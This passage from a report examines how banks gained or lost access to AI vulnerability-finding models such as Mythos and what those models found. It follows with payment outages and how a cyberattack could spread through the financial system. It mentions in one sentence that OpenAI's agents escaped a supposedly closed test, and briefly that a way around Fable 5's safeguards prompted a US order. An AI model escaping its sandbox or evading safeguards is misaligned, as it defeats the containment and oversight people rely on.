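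In September OpenAI promised a billion dollars of subsidised access, training and support, which it hoped defenders would use within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists community and regional banks among the priorities, alongside water utilities, electricity grids, local governments and charities, but doesn't give the banks' share. Small banks can also apply for Defense Access under Anthropic's October scheme, which takes applications from any organisation in a country that Anthropic serves.

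Chinese banks have no such route to Anthropic's models. Mosk explains that Anthropic doesn't offer its services in China or Russia, and that since September 2025 it has also excluded companies whose majority owners are in such places, wherever the companies operate. That would cover a Chinese bank's subsidiary in London. Mosk treats Hong Kong firms as excluded too.

### The US order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either model. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the government acted because there was a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could let users search for software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) adds that possible Chinese access to Mythos and a call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had reportedly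 alarmed officials.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In a statement that Kutler and Weldon quote, Anthropic said it had to "abruptly disable" both models for all its customers to comply. It presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. That probably explains why accounts of the suspension differ. Anthropic's other models stayed available, but Red Hot Cyber reports that every Glasswing partner lost Mythos 5. Banks lost a defensive tool because of a fault in a different product, which Anthropic had designed for the public.

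Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research".

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, decided that Mythos 5 had good enough safeguards for certain trusted partners. About 100 vetted American organisations, including banks and government agencies, could use it again. Fable 5 remained unavailable, as did Mythos 5 for foreign organisations. Swift, which is based in Belgium, presumably had to keep waiting while some American banks that use its network regained access.

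Anthropic then added a safeguard against that weakness. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, subject to conditions he had negotiated with the company. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Foreign Glasswing members may have waited longer, because Anthropic's notice about Mythos 5 mentions restored access only for "a set of US organizations".

The government was also involved in OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6. OpenAI previewed the model on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said this was not quite the process the company thought best.

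### Sovereign access risk

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises Australia's banks, uses the term "sovereign access risk" for the danger that a foreign government's decision could cut a bank off from a model it relies on. Banks already plan for a supplier's bankruptcy or technical failure. Anthropic had neither problem in June, but it had to obey the order regardless of its contracts with customers.

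The harm from a cut-off depends on what the bank uses the model for. A bank that was using Mythos 5 to look for old flaws in its code lost about two weeks if it was one of the vetted American organisations, and at least 19 days if it was not. This delay is annoying but rarely serious. A bank that relied on the model to investigate alarms overnight or prepare emergency patches could have lost access in the middle of an attack. It would then have needed trained staff or another tool ready to take over the same day.

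A second American model protects the bank if Anthropic has an outage or withdraws access, but probably not if the US government restricts both companies at once. An open-weight model is a better backup because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, though many of the best ones are Chinese and a bank may have reasons to distrust them. The bank should try the backup on its own systems before it needs it, since instructions and tests written for one model may work badly with another.

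Anthropic's current terms still leave foreign banks exposed to this risk. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, so a European payment operator that wants to test its central systems using a model with the fewest safeguards needs a foreign government's cooperation from the start.

### Does restriction give defenders time?

Anthropic limited access to Mythos mainly to give defenders a head start. In June it expected many other AI companies to have equally capable models within six to 12 months.

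The length of the head start depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Crisanto and colleagues cite a July estimate by AISI that the leading open models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The same paper gives a lag of about eight months for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. On AISI's estimate, an open model should have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November, four to seven months after the April announcement.

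In June that still looked some way off. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released that month, scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, less than half Mythos Preview's score, according to Mosk. By 8 December, AISI had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was then six months old, so the lag on those tests was at most six months. AISI's estimate has held up well, and so has Anthropic's forecast. OpenAI's Astra models are still clearly ahead. But a bank should now assume that a criminal can get a model roughly as capable as the one Anthropic considered too dangerous to release in April, and can use it without having to get past any company's filters.

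The head start was also much longer for some banks than for others. Before AISI's December result, JPMorganChase had about eight months with a Mythos model, and the nine British banks had about six months with GPT-5.5-Cyber. A bank that first applied to Anthropic in October had two months at most, and repairing a flaw in an old core system can easily take longer than that.

There is good evidence that early access helped those who had it. Mosk studied zero-days, defined here as flaws that attackers were already using by the time they were publicly disclosed. For the technology companies in Glasswing, the chance that a newly disclosed flaw was a zero-day fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms, and by about 60% relative to large firms elsewhere that had no access at the launch. Companies also repaired reported flaws as quickly as before, even though they were finding many more. This is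 what one would expect if they were finding flaws before attackers did.

Mosk's comparison supports giving defenders a model early more strongly than it supports keeping everyone else out. It compares defenders who got the model with those who didn't, so it can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had let many more defenders in, or had released a safeguarded version in April. The wider release of GPT-5.5 that month caused no obvious disasters.

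### Who was left out

The first complaints about fairness came from banks without access to Mythos Preview, some of which questioned in April whether JPMorganChase had received an advantage. One source told Sims and colleagues that the matter would probably be raised with the US Treasury. Banks could not simply buy access at the time, as they could buy more equipment or hire better engineers. All the launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power, in which the two AI companies help decide which defenders can use the best tools.

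Not every bank without access objected. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said in April that everyone was trying to get access, but he thought it right to limit it for the time being. His bank had more to lose than most from a long delay, so his support is more persuasive than Anthropic's defence of the policy.

The usual reply to the complaint is that outsiders benefit too. If a Glasswing member repairs a flaw in Linux, a bank in Osaka can install the same patch as a bank in New York. Mosk found that firms without Mythos also got more help from human researchers. After April, independent researchers who had previously worked only on the launch members' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They seem to have moved to where they could still find flaws, now that AI was searching the members' code.

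That reply works for shared software, but not for a bank's own programs, its network settings or the products of a small national supplier. No Glasswing member was going to search those. The extra patches also meant more work for outside banks, which had to install them as quickly as members did because attackers could study them too. But outside banks didn't have the best model to help test the patches or check their own systems. Bailey argued that cyber risk spills over too easily between connected banks for each country to handle it alone. If he's right, leaving foreign banks exposed was not in the interest of the American banks that deal with them every day.

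Widening access also adds risk, because an attacker might steal an account from any approved organisation. That was a strong reason for caution in April, when criminals would otherwise have had to use a much weaker model. It is less persuasive now that anyone can use Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Outside China and Russia, much of the formal exclusion of banks had ended by November, although poorer countries still face a wider gap in access. The remaining difference between banks is largely in staff. A large bank can nominate a team of certified testers for Red Team Access. A community bank with two security employees can apply for Defense Access and may get an answer in two days, but those two people must then check every flaw the model reports, usually in software that only the bank's supplier can repair.

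## How banks judge the risk and what the models have found

How much money and staff a bank devotes to one of these models after obtaining it depends partly on how seriously its managers take the threat. In April 2026, bank executives gave very different descriptions of that threat.

### What bank executives have said

C. S. Venkatakrishnan, the chief executive of Barclays, gave one of the strongest warnings. Sims and colleagues reported that on 17 April he called Mythos a serious threat to the global banking system and said similar, more powerful threats would probably follow. Christian Sewing of Deutsche Bank told journalists the same month that there was no panic at his bank over the model. He treated it as part of day-to-day risk management and something banks would have to live with.

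The table adds statements that S&P Global collected from earnings calls, and one from Bloomberg's *BofA’s Moynihan Joins Bank CEOs Warning About Mythos AI Risks* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Executive | View | Did the bank have Mythos Preview? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | Jeremy Barnum, finance chief, JPMorganChase | Part of a trend the bank has dealt with for a long time | Yes |
| 16 April | Robin Vince, chief executive, BNY | An "entirely predictable" development | Yes |
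| 17 April | Venkatakrishnan, Barclays | A serious threat to global banking | Not known |
| 23 April | Jacobo Díaz García, finance chief, Bankinter | A new tool for defenders as well as attackers | No |
| 29 April | Sergio Ermotti, chief executive, UBS | Cyber risk now matters as much as credit and market risk | No, but some of its suppliers did |
| 16 July | Brian Moynihan, chief executive, Bank of America | A big change in the amount of work and the speed required | Yes |

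These views are closer than they sound, because Venkatakrishnan was talking about the whole banking system and Sewing about his own bank, which could be well defended even if the system is in danger. Executives also have a reason to sound calm on an earnings call, because investors are listening. Moynihan's statement is probably the most useful of the six, since Bank of America had been working with the model for about three months by then.

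### What the repairs cost

Moynihan told analysts on 14 October that Bank of America had taken on 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos had found, according to CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026). They joined 3,000 existing technical staff in the second quarter and were still there in October, though Moynihan didn't expect to need them permanently. *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026) describes them as temporary hires who worked through patches and other fixes.

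Moynihan put the cost at more than 200 million dollars, but that includes an unspecified amount for work on the bank's money-laundering controls, which US authorities had ordered that week. At an assumed 150 dollars an hour, 1,000 contractors would cost roughly 6 million dollars a week, or 120 million over 20 weeks. A large scan with Mythos Preview costs about 31,000 dollars at list prices. Even if the assumed rate is far too high, Bank of America must have spent far more on dealing with the findings than on producing them.

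The bank expects its AI projects to bring in $250 million to $300 million in 2026. The repairs may therefore have used up much of this year's gain from AI, although some were already overdue.

### How a bank searches its own systems

If the bank in the earlier transfer example gets access to a Mythos model, its engineers first have to choose what to scan, because the model can produce reports much faster than they can check them. The payment service and the message queue are sensible places to start, since they handle money and an intruder might reach them from other programs. In May Anthropic began offering approved customers a tool that maps likely targets in a codebase, and another that has several copies of the model search different parts and then sorts the results. Using such a model well still takes preparation. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Reuters that his team spent an entire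 weekend working out how to use Mythos Preview before looking for any flaws.

A bank that bought its payment gateway from a supplier needs the supplier's permission to test it, and the contract may forbid reverse-engineering the software. The bank could ask the supplier to search for vulnerabilities and share the results. This is often better for both of them, because the supplier has the source code and would have to write any patch.

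The engineers then build a copy of the chosen systems with made-up accounts and no connection to the live network. They should also block internet access, except for the connection to the model, and watch what the model does, because OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly closed test in July. Source code may contain passwords and encryption keys, so engineers should remove these before sending the code to an outside company, which may store it for weeks.

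A copy of the bank's system is safer to attack than the real one, but it may leave out a serious flaw. For example, if staff have forgotten about an old reporting tool that can add payments to the queue, they won't include it in the copy. So the bank may also need a limited test on the live network at a quiet time, perhaps trying to move one penny between two of its own accounts. Even this test carries some risk, because an old program can crash when it receives a message in an unexpected format.

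People then have to check the model's findings. Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives an idea of how many findings are wrong. Six independent security firms did most of the checking for that scan.

| Stage by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Highly rated flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
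| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 |

About 9% of the checked reports were false alarms, and another 28% described real flaws that were less serious than the model had rated them. This is a good result for an automated tool, though these figures don't measure how many flaws the model missed. Banks will probably get more false alarms in their own old programs, where the model can't easily distinguish a mistake from an intended rule. If checking takes half a day per report, 1,000 serious reports would occupy one engineer for about two years. Anthropic reports that Glasswing members used outside firms to help check reports.

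The engineers then rank the confirmed flaws, including any that an attacker could chain together. A bank with 1,000 minor flaws has 499,500 possible pairs. Most are harmless because the two flaws are unrelated, but no team could check them all by hand. The bank can ask the model to look for dangerous combinations, then fix whichever flaw in each chain is easiest to remove. The repair team also needs the model's demonstration of the attack to confirm that the patch stops it.

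A source told Reuters in May that small banks lacked the processing power to use Mythos. The model runs on its provider's computers, so the source may have meant the computers banks would need to run test copies of their own systems.

### What banks say they have found

The most detailed account of banks' results is Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), published on 13 May and based mostly on unnamed sources. One source who knew the results said Mythos was finding several hundred to several thousand flaws of low to moderate severity. Several others said the model was very good at chaining such flaws into a serious one. Banks were fixing flaws in days that they might previously have left for weeks, and were hurrying to replace software that its makers would soon stop supporting. Two sources expected banks to take systems offline more often as a result.

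The large banks were also telling smaller ones what they had found. This helps most with widely used software. A small bank can check whether it runs the same old version of a database, for example, but gains little from hearing about a flaw in another bank's private code.

These accounts are plausible. A senior bank regulator, also unnamed, told Reuters that Mythos had proved as powerful as expected, and a bank would be unlikely to hire 1,000 contractors to fix only a handful of flaws. But "several hundred to several thousand" is a very wide range, and Reuters doesn't say how many banks it covers or whether people had confirmed the flaws. It is also unclear how many an older model would have found. Banks have good reason to keep the details secret until they fix the flaws, but they could publish totals without helping an attacker.

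Anthropic has described one other success at a bank, where Mythos Preview helped detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of 1.5 million dollars. The attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to arrange the transfer. The attack didn't exploit a software flaw at the bank, so the model may be useful against ordinary fraud too. Anthropic doesn't name the bank or explain what the model did that the bank's existing fraud checks could not.

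Firefox's developers have been much more open. They fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in one version of the browser, more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version. According to CBINEWS, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said the model could find every kind of flaw that people could, but had found none that a top human researcher would have missed. That is still a large change for banks, because few could ever afford to have top researchers read all their code.

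### Anthropic's figures for Project Glasswing

In the programme's first month or so, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'.

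The model found a way to forge the digital certificates that wolfSSL, a widely used open-source cryptography library, uses to recognise genuine websites. An attacker could have used this flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate to customers. The library's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

Repairs went more slowly, and by 22 May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts the total across all severities at 97 patched out of 1,596 reported, or about 6%. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number strange and complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

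The low number is not very surprising, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public and Anthropic had started only weeks earlier. Some maintainers had also asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is stronger, and later evidence has added to it. The security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and reported many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, and its dates did not show when each finding had become public. VulnCheck still considers AI tools very useful for finding flaws.

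### Measuring the effect on software makers

Mosk avoids relying on Anthropic's totals by using public records. The study covers 176,384 flaws that received a public catalogue number between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appeared only in China's national database. Mosk assigned each flaw to the companies whose products it affected. The main test compares 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms over the six months before and after the launch, using this equation:

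log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access + error

*N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having far more software than a small router maker, and the month effect removes anything that changed for every firm at once. *β* is the extra growth at firms with access. Mosk estimates it at 0.784, so disclosures at those firms rose to about 2.2 times what they would otherwise have been (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19).

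This estimate gives every firm the same weight, so it describes a typical member. A second method, which gives more weight to firms with many flaws, puts the increase at about 3.1 times. The firms' own security teams account for only about a third of the rise. Reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, mostly from people who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Some of the increase may therefore come from outsiders using public AI models.

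The choice of comparison group matters because other things were changing in 2026. If Mosk had compared the Glasswing firms only with their own past, the estimated effect of Mythos would have included the effect of any general improvement in AI tools. Chinese firms are a useful comparison because Anthropic never allowed them to use the model, whereas some other companies got access in June. The table shows how the result changes with the comparison group.

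| Comparison | Months after the launch | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | Six | 119% |
| The 27 Chinese firms that Mosk identified by name | Six | About 90% |
| Chinese firms and nine Russian ones | Six | 119% |
| Chinese firms, with a separate effect for Claude Opus 4.6 | Six | 63% |
| 26 large firms outside China | Two | 40% |

Adding Russian firms makes no difference because they had only ten flaws in the whole period. The 63% is more important. Chinese firms could not use any of Anthropic's models, so the headline figure partly measures the benefit of having Opus 4.6, which came out in February. But the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so the separate effect for Opus 4.6 probably includes some of the benefit of Mythos. The true effect of Mythos is perhaps between the two figures. The 40% covers only two months, and the gap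 with Chinese firms was also smaller then.

China's disclosure rules are another possible problem. Companies there must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and if officials had begun withholding more of them in April, the Glasswing firms would have looked better by comparison. Mosk found no sign of this. After the launch, Chinese firms published about 62 of their own flaws a month, up from 46, and outside researchers also reported more flaws in Chinese products.

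The types of flaw found are encouraging for banks. The number of flaws that can do the most damage rose to about two and a half times its previous level, and the number that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing authorisation check, roughly doubled. This suggests that AI-assisted searches can find mistakes like the one in the batch-payment example, as well as memory errors.

### Did the extra flaws get repaired or attacked?

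Mosk checked whether software makers had become slower at repairs by looking at flaws reported to them through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys findings from outside researchers. The time from report to patch did not increase, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors also passed on fixes as quickly as before, with a median of one day. Both measures include only flaws that have become public, so they would miss a company that repairs those promptly while thousands of other flaws wait in a private queue.

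The gap between flaws found and flaws disclosed may be large. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, whereas Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic's covers about 50 partners and counts discoveries, most of which were still secret. But they suggest that repair was delaying disclosure.

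Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change significantly relative to large firms outside China. The share can fall without a drop in exploited flaws if firms publish more flaws. For example, if attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws and later 14 of 2,200, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.6%.

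The same arithmetic weakens the finding that flaws became about 70% less likely to be zero-days. The number of zero-days did not fall, so there is no evidence yet that defenders removed flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. Mosk describes the fall in the exploited share as "suggestive rather than established". Over three months, the fall was no longer statistically significant in the comparison with Chinese firms. The counts of exploited flaws rule out a doubling of attacks but are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

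### What reaches a bank

Mosk's study can't show whether banks became safer. JPMorganChase is one of the 13 Glasswing firms, but the data include no flaws for it, because flaws in a bank's private software rarely appear in a public catalogue. The data also include none for the five large American banks among the 26 comparison firms. According to Reuters, four of those five had access to Mythos Preview by May, so they would be a poor comparison group for JPMorganChase even if the data existed.

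Banks benefit only once they install their suppliers' patches. Mosk's monthly averages for four suppliers that many banks use show how many more patches there are to install.

| Supplier | Flaws a month, January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| IBM | 48 | 49 | 244 |
| Cisco | 28 | 30 | 75 |
| Oracle | 28 | 67 | 719 |
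| Total | 203 | 323 | 1,629 |

A bank won't use every product these companies make, and one update often fixes many flaws. But a bank that used the same share of their products throughout would have gone from checking about 200 flaws a month to about 1,600.

FIS, one of the three companies that provide most American banks' core systems, has begun to issue security patches every month and is more than doubling its investment in cybersecurity, according to *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws* (Wong, 2026). Regular patches are easier to plan for than surprise ones, but a small bank that used to test FIS updates a few times a year may struggle to test them every month.

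### What a study of banks would need

The number of flaws a bank finds is a bad measure of its safety, because a bank that searches harder will find more and would look less safe than one that doesn't search. Researchers would do better to count confirmed serious flaws that are still open and record how long each bank takes to install a fix on every affected machine. They would also need to count actual break-ins, losses and outages the fixes caused. Serious break-ins at any one bank are rare, so a study would have to cover many banks over several years or also use simulated attacks.

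It would also need a fair comparison. The banks that got Mythos Preview in April were among the largest in the United States, with bigger security teams than almost anyone else. Comparing them with community banks would mostly measure the difference in size. A better design would compare banks of similar size that gained access at different times, starting with their records from before April. Those records are confidential, so the researchers would probably need a supervisor to collect them and to make every bank count flaws the same way.

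## How an attack could spread through the financial system

A break-in at one bank becomes a problem for the financial system if it stops other banks from working or leaves them short of money. Suppose 20 banks run the batch-payment program with the incomplete check, and attackers find the flaw before the banks do. Money starts leaving business accounts, so the banks switch the program off, and salaries and supplier payments don't arrive. The banks that expected those payments have less cash than they planned, and some struggle to make their own. Customers whose wages haven't arrived wonder whether their bank is safe and move their money.

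Past disruptions have reached the cash shortage stage, but none of those described below caused a general loss of confidence. No study has found a financial crisis driven by AI.

### Twenty banks and one program

Concentration risk is the danger that many banks are disrupted together because they depend on the same provider or software. In the table, each of 20 banks has a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given year, and the only thing that varies is how many programs they share.

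| | 20 separate programs | Four programs, five banks each | One shared program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks that fail | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 18.2% | 3.9% | 1% |
| Chance that at least five fail | 0.00014% | 3.9% | 1% |
| Chance that at least ten fail | Practically zero | 0.06% | 1% |

If 20 banks run separate programs, each with an independent 1% chance of an outage in any year, some bank has an outage every five or six years on average, and the other 19 can lend it money or handle urgent payments. The chance that all 20 fail in the same year is 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰. If they all share one such program, that chance is one in 100. A supervisor might miss this danger because the shared program would probably have the better record. It has a 90% chance of running for ten years without an outage, compared with 13% for the separate programs.

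A shared supplier can also be the better choice. Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, point out that a large provider can spend more on security than any one of its customers. If that cut the annual chance of an outage from 1% to 0.2%, the average number of bank outages would fall by four-fifths. But each year there would still be a 0.2% chance of an outage at all 20 banks at once, which could do far more harm than 20 outages spread over many years.

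Banks that share a flaw won't necessarily fail together. If each bank runs its own copy of the program, attackers have to break into each one separately, and a group with a few skilled people might manage one a week. The other 19 banks would then have time to react. Adrian and colleagues at the IMF worry that AI will let attackers exploit the same weakness at many institutions within a short period. If that happened, banks would move from the first column of the table towards the last without changing any of their software.

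The chain breaks at this point if firms patch before the attack or use several suppliers. A supplier can also limit the damage from its own mistakes by releasing updates in stages. CrowdStrike did not do this with a faulty update to its security software in July 2024. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but engineers had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Staff at some banks couldn't log in, and the London Stock Exchange's company news service stopped publishing, although share trading continued. The outage involved no attacker, but it shows that faster security updates can cause the same kind of shared failure they are meant to prevent.

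### When a supplier stops working

In January 2023 criminals attacked ION Trading UK, whose software banks and brokers use to process derivatives trades. Several European and American firms had to process trades by hand, according to Kotidis and Schreft. One broker, StoneX, couldn't check payments and transfer requests, which delayed its clearing and execution services. The American derivatives regulator postponed its weekly report on traders' positions because firms couldn't send accurate data on time. But the markets stayed open, largely because staff could still do the essential work, though more slowly.

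Most technology failures at European financial firms seem to stop at about this point. The firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. About a third affected more than one country, and only 10% were cybersecurity incidents. The incidents generally had a limited direct effect on customers. Almost a third were linked to suppliers or other outside firms, according to *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026), a summary from CNMV, the Spanish securities regulator. These figures are reassuring about ordinary failures, but one year of mostly small incidents is very weak evidence about the chance of a rare, large one.

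Kotidis and Schreft found that keeping a second supplier on standby wasn't realistic for the banks they studied, because a full set of core services is expensive, competing products don't work together, and switching between them is complicated. The banks relied instead on cheaper fallbacks, such as typing payments into a website. These fallbacks help only if they don't depend on the part that has failed and staff already have permission to use them.

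### Payments that don't arrive

On Thursday 27 February 2025, both of the euro area's main settlement systems stopped working. T2 handles large payments between banks, and T2S settles trades in shares and bonds. A storage component had failed at the same time as the mechanism that should have taken over from it, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*. The report gives the length of the outages as about ten hours for T2 and eight for T2S. These figures look reversed, since ESMA's *treatment of settlement fails with respect to the CSDR penalty mechanism* lists the problems as starting at 8:07 a.m. for T2S and 10:15 for T2.

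Technicians at first suspected an error in the database that the two systems share. Switching to the backup site would have copied such an error, so they did not switch until nearly four in the afternoon (Reuters, *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown*, 2025). Settlement resumed at six. Crisis managers had meanwhile opened an emergency channel, but banks had to enter every payment by hand, and it carried only a few dozen. The two systems normally handle hundreds of thousands of payments a day.

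More than 15,000 Greeks, most of them elderly or poor, got their welfare payments late, and many people in Austria had to wait for their salaries or pensions. A Dutch broker told Reuters that some clients had to pay interest on loans that never reached them. Staff at several central banks worked through the night to clear the queue before Friday, which was the end of the month and payday for many public-sector workers. Alistair Milne, a finance professor at Loughborough, said that a second day would have forced banks to decide whether to credit customers with money that hadn't yet arrived.

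The repair came in time partly because the hardware happened to fail on a Thursday. Kotidis and Schreft note that attackers can choose the most damaging moment. An attack might also take longer to repair. The fear of copying a database error was mistaken in this case, but it would be reasonable after a break-in, and engineers might need days to establish which records they could trust.

The ECB drew up 20 actions after the outage and had completed most of them by the end of 2025. Slides from the ECB (2026) describe a trial in which participants settle very critical payments through a contingency system. T2 still had two short outages in the early hours of 29 June and 6 July 2026. The same software update caused both, and the second lasted about 40 minutes, according to The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026).

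Kotidis and Schreft's study has the best measurements of a deliberate attack. They used confidential American data on an attack on a supplier to banks that lasted several days, and they don't reveal the date or the supplier's name. When the supplier took its systems offline to contain the damage, more than 50 banks and other institutions lost their usual connection to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments.

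On the first day these institutions sent 81% fewer payments than a week earlier, and the total value fell by 72%. Payments vary from week to week for other reasons, so Kotidis and Schreft also compared the affected banks with unaffected ones that were paying the same recipients on the same day. They estimated that the attack reduced the value of payments by 46% on the first day, 20% in the middle of the episode and 18% on the last day. These estimates are probably lower than the raw drop partly because they average over pairs of banks instead of measuring the total value.

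The affected banks normally sent 0.7% of the value on Fedwire, so a 46% drop disrupted about 0.32% of the total. Even the raw drop of 72% would have disrupted only 0.5%. The largest American banks, which send most of the money, connect to Fedwire directly and did not need the supplier. This is encouraging, but we can infer little from it about an attack on one of those banks or on Fedwire itself.

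The affected banks could send payments only through Fedwire's website and telephone service, which usually accepts three payments per call. They were slow to switch, and only 74% sent any payments on the first day, compared with 93% normally. They sent larger payments later in the day, and the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, which raised the value they sent by 6%.

### Banks short of cash

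Banks use the payments they receive to fund much of what they send. Suppose a bank starts the day with £80 million, expects to receive £220 million and has to pay out £290 million. If £50 million of the expected money doesn't arrive, the bank is £40 million short. It can borrow, use other reserves or delay its own payments. If it delays them, other banks become short too.

Kotidis and Schreft found this kind of shortage at banks that had never used the supplier. A bank whose exposure to the affected banks was 1% higher received 0.7% less from them on the first day. Smaller banks with little spare cash tended to borrow from the Federal Reserve, larger ones borrowed from the market, and the very largest used their reserves. Meanwhile, money built up at the affected banks because they could still receive payments but had trouble sending them. Their reserves rose by 16% relative to those of other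 banks.

The shortage did not spread further. Lending and longer opening hours gave banks that had been waiting for money time to catch up by sending more of their own payments in the evening. The remaining drop in their payments was slightly too small to be statistically significant.

Simulations of larger attacks are more alarming. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that a successful attack on one of the five biggest American banks would affect more than a third of the assets in the payment network, according to Finextra's *Bank cyberattack could hit whole financial system*. If other banks held on to their cash in response, the payments not made could exceed two and a half times America's daily GDP. It makes sense for a bank to hoard cash when it doesn't know who will be able to pay it, but the shortage gets worse if many banks do so. Kotidis and Schreft caution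 that such simulations depend on assumptions about how banks react and leave out their fallback plans, so the New York figures are best treated as a severe case.

A central bank can usually stop a cash shortage by lending against good collateral. Adrian and colleagues want central banks' contingency plans to cover such lending during a cyber crisis. But in February 2025 the central banks' own systems, T2 and T2S, were both down, and banks had trouble moving the collateral they needed. A central bank therefore also needs a way to lend when its main payment system is unavailable.

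### Loss of confidence

A bank that suffers an outage still owns its loans and bonds. If it restores its records, it can repay its depositors, so they have less reason to panic than if the bank had lost the money on bad loans. TSB's customers faced months of disruption in 2018, but only about 80,000 of roughly five million switched to another bank that year.

Customers would have more reason to worry if attackers altered the records and the bank couldn't say who owned what. An offline bank can't pay out much money, which may delay a run there, but people might withdraw from healthy banks that use the same supplier while they still can. Withdrawals can be very fast. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's depositors tried to take out $42 billion in one day, though not because of a cyberattack. Adrian and colleagues add that AI-generated disinformation and impersonation could increase volatility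 when markets are already under stress.

Deposit insurance reassures people with smaller balances, and central bank lending covers withdrawals at a solvent bank, but neither can reconstruct a customer's balance. To do that, a bank needs a recent copy of its accounts that an intruder can't reach, and it needs to have practised restoring from it. It also needs to tell customers quickly which services have failed and when it expects them back, because rumours can spread if it says nothing.

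### Who pays for the protection

Suppose a supplier has 20 bank customers, and a serious outage would cost each of them £10 million and the supplier £30 million. The chance of an outage is 2% a year, and spending an extra £1 million a year on security would halve it.

| Who benefits | Expected saving a year |
|---|---|
| Each bank | £100,000 |
| All 20 banks | £2 million |
| The supplier | £300,000 |

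The extra security is worth £2.3 million a year to the group, but neither the supplier nor any single bank would gain enough to justify paying for it alone. The banks could contribute £50,000 each and all would be better off, but each would do better still if the other 19 paid. The calculation also leaves out losses to other banks waiting for payments and employees waiting for wages, who have no contract with the supplier.

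Kotidis and Schreft explain that in real markets, a bank often can't observe how secure its supplier is and may be tempted to assume that someone else has checked. Because changing supplier is difficult, a supplier with poor security may lose few customers. Aldasoro and colleagues apply the same reasoning to finding flaws in shared code, and conclude that authorities have good reason to coordinate the search and the sharing of results.

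This argument has limits. A supplier that fears for its reputation may spend more than its contracts require, and large banks can demand audits. Public ownership doesn't solve the problem by itself. After the TARGET outage, the lawyer Paul Harris told Reuters that firms would probably find it harder to get compensation from a central bank than from a private company. More security also isn't always worth the money. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution told Reuters that a payment system that never fails may cost more than putting up with a few hours of delay. The case for public intervention is strongest where one failure would stop many banks at once, because the private and public benefits differ most there.

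### The CFC-Prop model

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, September 2026) presents CFC-Prop, a simulation that tries to quantify the whole chain. It simulates an attack on a company that supplies AI services, such as fraud screening, to banks. The simulated system has 60 AI vendors, 220 banks, 2,476 links between vendors and banks, and 1,400 debts between banks, all generated by computer.

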